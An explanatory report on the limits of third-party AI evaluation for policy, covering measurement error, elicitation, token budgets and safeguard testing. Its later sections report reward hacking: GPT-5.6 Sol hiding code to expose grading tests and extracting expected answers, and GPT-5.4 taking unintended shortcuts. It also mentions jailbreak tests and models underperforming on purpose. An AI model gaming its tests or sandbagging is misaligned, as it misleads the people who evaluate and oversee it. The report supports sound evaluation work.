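# What Third Parties Can and Cannot Reliably Measure About AI Systems for Policy

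## What third parties measure, and what makes a measurement reliable

Third-party evaluation is the testing of AI systems by people independent of the companies that built them. Government institutes, non-profits, university researchers and private firms all do this work. They mostly test the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, and look above all for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone grow a dangerous virus. Governments have come to rely on the results because they would otherwise have to take a developer's word for what its product can do.

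Officials rarely start with a question that a test can answer. They want to know whether to allow a model's release, buy it for a ministry or restrict its use. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained network and run it on their own machines. Suppose a government has to decide whether its agencies may use it. No test returns a yes or a no. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, breaks the matter into narrower questions: how capable the model is overall, how good it is at hacking, how easily an attacker can hijack it while it handles somebody's email and documents, and whether it refuses dangerous requests. (The centre took the name CAISSI later in 2026.)

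The model's results varied by test. CAISI put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older, and its hacking ability level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, but it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. An official buying software to sort a ministry's mail would care most about the hijacking result, while one worried about criminal hackers would look at the hacking scores. CAISI dated its assessment three weeks after the weights went online, too late to inform the decision to release them. The United States does have a pre-release testing scheme, which Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes as voluntary. It covers only hacking ability, and according to the Federation of American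 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the threshold for selecting models for early government access is classified.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network, and a system is that network together with its tools, instructions, filters and interface. If a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot to block questions about nerve agents, the system will not answer them, though the underlying model may be able to.

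Evaluators choose which of these to test based on the claim they want to support. To measure the abilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, CAISI tested versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. To measure safeguards, it tested the configurations that the public gets. A hacking score from the capability tests therefore applies to versions that ordinary customers cannot use, not to the public product.

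CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers rather than using Z.ai's online service. It warned that tests of the service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Small parts of a system also affect results. On mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than specify the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Any result therefore depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out an ability.

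### Four kinds of property

**Capability** is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on thirteen simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once. Counting an attack as completed after one success is a sensible way to score capability, because one success shows that the model can do it.

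**Propensity** is what a model tends to do when left to choose. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. One instance is weak evidence of propensity, so the evaluator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions. Evaluators also can't infer propensity from capability, because a model able to break into a network might never do so unasked, and a much weaker model might disobey often.

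**Safeguard performance** is how well refusals, filters and monitors stop people who try to get past them. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a piece of text written to defeat refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build working attacks on known software flaws, step by step and without any mention of criminal purposes. A single verdict of "good" or "bad" safeguards would have hidden that difference. Because anyone who has an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, CAISI treats these figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

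The last property is a system's **effects on users**. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, gives as examples how far a system can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. Another example is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. Measuring any of these directly requires human participants, which makes the work slow and expensive.

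CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measures capability and safeguards. It does not measure the model's propensity, meaning how it behaves when left to choose, or its effects on the people who use it. That scope is reasonable, but even if every score were favourable, a government would still not know whether the model deceives its users. Of these four areas, propensity is the least settled. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensity.

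### Who does the testing

Two government institutes do much of the public work of measuring AI systems. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, for the ability to act autonomously, for weak safeguards and for effects on society. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that UK AISI does not intend to set mandatory requirements for developers. In the United States, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses the models of foreign rivals. The two institutes sometimes work together, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model due for open-weight release.

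The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Among the non-profit evaluators, METR is best known for estimating the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. Apollo Research looks for deception and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Academics design many of the tests that others use. For example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the hacking benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Auditors check a company's claims and records against set criteria.

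Commercial firms also take part. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with CAISSI. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). However, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, found that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

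An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers learned during training.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes a test's reliability from its construct validity. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines reliability as agreement between measurements under the same conditions. Construct validity is agreement between the test and the thing it is meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice biology test may give a model the same score every time and still provide little evidence about whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work with that model's help.

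Reliability is the easier of the two to check. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4 and Opus 4.8 a score of 90.9, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error estimates how far chance alone might move a score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8 points, so a half-point gap is too small to justify ranking one model above the other. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, Opus 4.8 led by 19 points against a standard error of about 6, a gap that chance would seldom produce.

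Researchers often leave out the arithmetic, though it is simple. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Validity is harder to establish, and biology shows why it matters. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Governments, however, worry about whether a model could help an untrained person do laboratory work, and nobody knew how well the score predicted that.

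*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The study's 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks they tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no protocols. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

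This does not prove that the models were useless. Only nine participants finished, and the 95% confidence interval on the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The laboratory trial measures something much closer to the danger than the question test does, but much less precisely.

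The result changes again when novices do no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models often did even better alone, which means the users were not getting the best out of them. A minister who asks whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology could therefore get the answer "yes, fourfold" or "not detectably", depending on which of two careful studies of models from the same year the answer is based on, and either would be right about what the researchers measured.

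Laboratory work requires manual skill that a chatbot cannot supply, but this seems to explain only part of the gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Evidently, a model that can answer well-formed exam questions may still fail to tell a confused beginner what to order. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so we cannot assume that the trial's result, though sound, applies to current systems.

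*EvalSafetyGap* divides validity into several parts, which suggest asking whether a biology test's questions cover the relevant work, including the manual steps, whether its scores track other measures of dangerous skill or merely rise with general scientific knowledge, and whether those scores predict what people manage to do outside the test. An expert can judge coverage by reading the questions. Judging prediction requires evidence from outside the test, and trials like the one above are rare. Guidance on running them is still in draft. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on its proposed practices for evaluating uplift.

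### Evaluations, assessments and audits

People use the words "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, but the difference matters when a result reaches a government. The glossary to OpenAI's playbook defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and reviews of a company's processes. DualChem is a tool for evaluations, and an assessment might combine its scores with a review of how the developer monitors its users. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes much deeper assessments, in which independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems, because some risks depend on how a company uses its own models, which outside tests do not measure.

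An audit verifies a company's claims against a standard. The closest current practice is what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests, examine whether its methods measure what they are supposed to, and check the reasoning from results to conclusions. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows that rerunning tests is not enough, because a company's scores can be accurate and still give too favorable an impression of its model. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, mainly to check its own set-up. Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written itself and that had not leaked into training data.

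An audit also needs a standard, and AI evaluation mostly lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities did not exist. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge"; its own voluntary practices were a draft, open for comment until March 2026. UK AISI had earlier judged the science too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. An official who receives a document called an audit should ask which standard the auditor applied. If there was none, the document is an assessment, and its worth depends on the evidence and judgement behind it.

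## From a test score to a claim about a system

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks. To get that figure, someone chose the tasks, built the software through which the model acts, decided how long it could work on each task, ran it and marked the results. Someone must then decide what claim the figure supports. A mistake at any of these steps can make the final claim wrong, and repeating the test exposes only some of these mistakes.

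### How evaluators arrive at a score

The choice of tasks determines what a score can measure. METR derives its time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, from problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each problem is self-contained and a computer can mark the answer. Most paid work has neither quality, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Changing the tasks can also change the estimated trend. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizons' doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) thought the new tasks likely had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

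*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, although the same models kept improving on work that a computer can check. An evaluator who had tested only coding would have had no grounds to claim that the models had or lacked research judgement.

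A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, lets it retry and carries out its actions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which replaces the early part of a session with a summary so that the session fits in the model's context window. Evaluators often adjust the harness to each model. METR does this on a small set of development tasks, then tests the model on a larger, separate set. UK AISI also separates development tasks from test tasks, because tuning a harness on the test tasks would inflate the score.

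The evaluator also sets a budget, which limits the time, money, steps or tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt may use. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. These could in theory be finished in a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Scoring is simple when evaluators can check success with a hidden set of software tests or a secret file on the target computer. For open-ended answers, they often use a second language model with a marking guide, and UK AISI calibrates such graders against the marks of human experts. Even on right-or-wrong tasks, evaluators must choose which answers to count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study of seven benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers and counted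 a run as a success if any was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

The claim that a score can support depends on the purpose of the test set-up. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. A capability claim requires the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would plausibly have, a safeguard claim requires the strongest credible attack, and a comparison requires the same conditions for every model. These requirements conflict. In one set of hacking tests, UK AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. It knew that the cap would understate what the models could do. The resulting figures are useful for ranking models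 but are a poor guide to the most that any of them could achieve.

### Sampling error

The 100 hacking tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluator might have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60 successes in 100 tasks, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 10 points, so the data are consistent with a true rate from 50% to 70%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

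Tasks are seldom independent. Suppose the hundred tasks consist of twenty groups of five, each built around the same kind of software flaw. A model will tend to solve or fail all five tasks in a group, depending on whether it understands the flaw. This multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With *m* = 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises to about 8.5 points and the interval widens to plus or minus 17. The 100 tasks then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

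Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a test had 100 such tasks with six attempts at each, and the model succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, treating all 600 attempts as independent would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The correct figure is about 4.2, only slightly better than the 5 points from a single attempt at each task. Reducing it below 4.1 would require adding new tasks, however many times the existing ones were repeated.

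The problem is worst at the top of the range, which interests governments most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR had put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to a test set with few very long tasks, and said that for many of these METR had only guessed how long a human would need. An official can't tell from such an interval whether a model has passed a threshold of, say, 24 hours. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing tests where uncertainty is high and stopping them where estimates are precise, but it doesn't fix the shortage of long tasks.

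### What zero failures can show

Evaluators of safeguards often hope to see no failures at all. When they see none, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean record is still plausible. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

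After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures over 10 million uses. An evaluator would need three million trials without a failure to lower that bound to one in a million, or ten failures over the same 10 million uses. An automated test of short prompts might run that many trials, but a test in which experts spend hours on each attack could not.

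Small samples leave even more uncertainty. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten step-by-step hacking tasks that CAISI gave it, which is good evidence that the model usually complies but weak evidence that it always does. A refusal rate as high as 26% would still produce ten straight non-refusals about one time in twenty, according to the exact calculation, which is slightly more accurate than 3/*n* for so few trials.

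The rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to a single trial than to 300. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. An attacker who finds the one phrasing in ten thousand that works can send it repeatedly, so the average failure rate over ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often that attacker will succeed.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

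One legitimate success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it ran out of budget or lacked a tool it needed.

A test with a low token limit can greatly underestimate a model's ability, as in UK AISI's work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long chain of attack steps. According to OpenAI's summary of that work, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still rising at the highest limit. The score at 10 million tokens was accurate for that budget but understated the model's full ability, and the score at 100 million may have understated it too.

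The gain from a larger token budget varies greatly between tests. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although they used only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, the gain was 11.9 points. Scores on a medical benchmark and a software-engineering benchmark each rose by about 0.3 points. A larger budget seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

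Some curves flatten as models use more tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step UK AISI range, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but it describes only one harness, and performance might improve again with another.

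Newer models also benefit more from a large token budget than older ones do. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Before November 2025, many models got stuck early and gained little from extra tokens. A budget that captured nearly all of an older model's ability may therefore miss much of its successor's, and a chart of scores at that budget would understate progress.

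Token limits mainly affect results on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's report on UK AISI's research, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. Under a limit of 10 million tokens, a model would on average run out long before it finished a week's work, even if it knew how to do it.

Test scores also depend on how much feedback the model gets. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, further attempts at Humanity's Last Exam raised the success rate by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points without that information. The higher figure is a fair guide to hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, but it would be misleading for a novice asking how to grow a virus, who has nobody to check the answers.

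### Expected cost per success

A success rate alone can give the wrong impression of a threat because attackers can succeed more often by making more attempts. If each attempt costs $50 and 5% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, at an expected cost of $50/0.05, or $1,000, per success. Most criminals could afford that, even though a 5% success rate makes the model seem weak.

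Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from tests of a leading model. The model solved a challenge involving the misuse of cryptography in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, for an expected cost of $224 per success. Another challenge required it to exploit a known flaw and move through a network. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks with such manageable costs as practically solved.

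The $1,000 in the example is an average, and what an attacker actually spends depends on luck. About 36% of attackers who paid for 20 attempts would still have nothing, and an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to budget for 59 attempts, or $2,950. The calculation also has to be done separately for each task, because a 5% average over a whole benchmark might mean that the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A success would then cost $50 on the first kind of task and be impossible on the second. GPT-5 always solved or never solved many of its tasks, which suggests that real benchmarks are partway towards that extreme.

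Expected cost also depends on where the evaluator stops each run. A very small budget makes each success expensive because almost no runs succeed, while a very large one makes the evaluator pay for long runs in which the model made a fatal mistake hours ago. UK AISI and Irregular found a low point in expected cost between these extremes and suggest that evaluators look for it, since a sensible attacker would do the same.

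Even a complete failure tells us something about cost if the evaluator reports the money spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. The $2 test rules out almost nothing. But if the $10,000 paid for many separate attempts and none succeeded, the 95% bound from the 3/*n* rule implies an expected cost per success of at least a third of the total, or about $3,300.

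Expected cost doesn't help much when failure has consequences. A spy agency attacking a closely watched network may get only one try before the defenders notice, so the success rate matters more than the price. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests should include active defenders. Until they do, a low expected cost on an undefended range shows that a model can carry out the attack cheaply when nobody is trying to stop it. Because prices fall, Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar figures so that readers can update the estimate later.

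### Contamination, refusals, broken tasks and reward hacking

Adding more tasks to an evaluation reduces sampling error but not the hazards described below, so a score can have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

Contamination means that a model has already seen the tasks or their answers, usually in its training data, and can score by remembering them. This may explain why GLM-5.2 looked better on public coding benchmarks than on CAISI's own test. A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem on which the model apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Whether this counts against the model depends on the claim being made. The result is poor evidence that GPT-5.4 could have done the mathematics unaided,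 but mathematicians also search the literature, and a user would be glad to have the answer. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work.

Refusals, by contrast, can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 40%. Leaving them out gives 40 of 70, or 57%, but the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. No statistical correction can determine how many of the refused tasks the model would have solved, so it is better to test a version that does not refuse. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and developers have also given such versions to CAISI. An evaluator who cannot get one should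 at least report how many tasks the model refused.

Broken tasks can bias a score in either direction. A missing file may make a task impossible, or a marking program may reject a correct solution because it lacks a detail that was not in the instructions. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 90%, and the shortfall looks like a limit on its ability. Other faults make tasks too easy, such as an answer left in a folder that the model can open. Evaluators find these faults mainly by reading transcripts, the records of what the model did. The faults matter more as models improve, because once a model solves nearly everything, broken tasks may cause a large share of its remaining failures.

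Reward hacking is harder to deal with because the model itself finds a way around the task. OpenAI reports that when METR tested GPT-5.4, the model's successes initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes relied on shortcuts the task designers had not intended, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. More than half of the original estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the same runs.

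Three months after the GPT-5.4 estimate, the same problem made a measurement unusable. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

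| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

All three methods have a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving it out avoids both errors, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead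 of its rivals.

How often a model cheats also depends partly on the test. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task affect the rate, so two careful evaluators could measure different rates of cheating in the same model. Because models sometimes cheat, a capability score can be treated as a lower bound only after somebody has checked the successes. GPT-5.4's 13 hours was not a lower bound, because some of the successes behind it were not real. The same is true of a score that rests on remembered answers.

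### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Before approving a release, governments usually want to know that a model cannot help with a serious attack, which is a claim about the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of behaviour cannot provide this assurance. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has found everything a model can do. A model that fails a test may later succeed with more training, a better harness or a new way of using it.

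The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. The model succeeded on 5% of the tests. The Naptime project then gave the same model a new harness, and it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them when it could try repeatedly. An official who took the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated even its first-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen.

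Models can learn from material they are given. A model that has most of the component skills for an attack but failed every complete task in the test might acquire the missing skill from a manual that the user pastes in. So finding a gap in a model's knowledge does not show that the gap will last.

Engineers rarely know exact limits, so they test hard and then add a margin. An evaluator could do the same by using the best available harness, a large budget, further training and a version of the model without refusals, and then assuming that real attackers will do somewhat better. Irregular proposes such a buffer in its cost estimates, because attackers may have better agents or know better ways to elicit a skill.

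The reply works fairly well for token budgets. UK AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the number of tokens doubled. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, an attacker using 500 million tokens would succeed about 48% of the time, and an evaluator could state that figure as the margin. The extrapolation might fail, but a reader can see what it assumes, and another evaluator can test it by running the tasks with more tokens.

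A curve of scores against tokens is much less useful for predicting gains from new methods. Naptime's gain on GPT-4 Turbo came from a better harness, and a curve drawn under the old harness would not have predicted it. An evaluator could instead base a margin on how far older models' scores rose after their release, which would at least be better than guessing. But a margin based on typical gains would not cover a jump from 5% to 71%, and almost every model would fail if the margin were wide enough to do so.

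Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the worry is misuse by people, evaluators don't have to find everything a model can do, only more than attackers will. This is possible in principle if evaluators can retrain the model or use a version without safety training and attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any evaluation at the time met this condition, and they warn that a state might have more skill and money than the testers. Evaluators also lose their advantage if somebody steals the weights. They never have it with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the evaluation ends.

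Their concession does not cover a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out, and it might also hold back during the test. Comparing evaluators with human attackers would not reveal either.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests do not establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, but strong elicitation with a safety margin is still useful to officials. If a model's weights are secure, an evaluator may be able to support the claim that attackers with a stated budget and today's methods are unlikely to get a specified kind of help from it. The claim needs a date, because new methods will weaken it. It is very weak for open-weight models and for attackers better equipped than the evaluator.

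### What an evaluation report needs to state

A reader can judge such a claim only if the evaluator reports how the score was produced. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that third-party reports state the claim the evaluation is meant to support, describe the tasks, and identify the exact system, including its tools, harness and safeguards. It also recommended that reports give the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where it applies. Under the same recommendations, evaluators should explain how they elicited the result, how they looked for contamination, refusals, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. If performance was still rising when the budget ran out, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower-bound estimate.

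OpenAI has an interest in how these tests are run, since outsiders test its models. It also asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Codex is a reasonable choice for finding out what OpenAI's customers can do, but a doubtful one for ranking rival models, because a developer's harness may suit its own models best. McFadyen and colleagues, who have no product to sell, recommend the more demanding practice of reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets.

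UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes what a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union agrees on. The network's members hold that evaluators should set their objective before they build a test, check transcripts for faults, report estimates of uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

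These recommendations would produce a longer claim about the model that solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The evaluator might report that a named version without refusals solved 60 of 100 private tasks, with a 95% interval of 43% to 77% after allowing for related tasks. It might add that each attempt had up to 50 million tokens in a specified harness, that success was still rising at that limit, and that reviewers had read the successful runs and rejected those in which the model cheated. This would be more useful to a minister than "60%", but the evaluator might have to withhold some of it from the public. The network's members have not settled how much to publish, because details that let another laboratory repeat a hacking test may also help someone carry out the hacking.

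## Measuring what a system can do

Asking a model questions is the cheapest way to measure its capability. Evaluators can also give it practical tasks, measure how long those tasks take people, or test how much better people perform with the model's help. These methods get progressively closer to measuring the effects that governments worry about, but they also cost more and take longer.

### Question sets

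DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI built with CAISSI, covers chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone trying to cause harm. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, which Scale keeps private so that models aren't trained on them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%.

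With 600 questions, chance has little effect on the score. If the questions are independent, the 95% interval around 67% extends about 4 points each way. The meaning of 67% is less clear, because nobody knows what score would make a model dangerous. For comparison, Scale tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. The best model working alone scored about twice as high as the unaided graduates.

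The graduates with AI did no better than the average model alone, so they may not have made full use of the models. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much help a novice could get, but an experiment on chemistry graduates, who are not novices, cannot settle that. Refusals probably had only a modest effect on the models' scores, because the models answered most questions even when they recognised the potential for misuse.

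An accuracy score doesn't measure most of what a would-be attacker has to do, such as obtaining materials, carrying out the work and noticing when it has gone wrong. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. That means identifying which bottleneck the model removes and how much it changes the speed, scale or expertise involved. For example, two models could both score 67% on DualChem even if one mostly answered questions a textbook could answer and the other solved the problems that stop most people.

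A well-written question also helps the model by telling it what matters. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) removed that help. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent received the records up to each decision and had to choose the next step. The company marked the agent's choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

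On LabBench, the agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, and they would have received credit for it on a question set. However, LabBench is small and allowed only one attempt per task, and a laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Agent tasks give a model a computer and a goal, and a program checks whether the model succeeded. The most realistic hacking tasks take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Evaluators can report how many steps of an attack the model completed or how often it finished the whole attack, and the two figures can give very different impressions.

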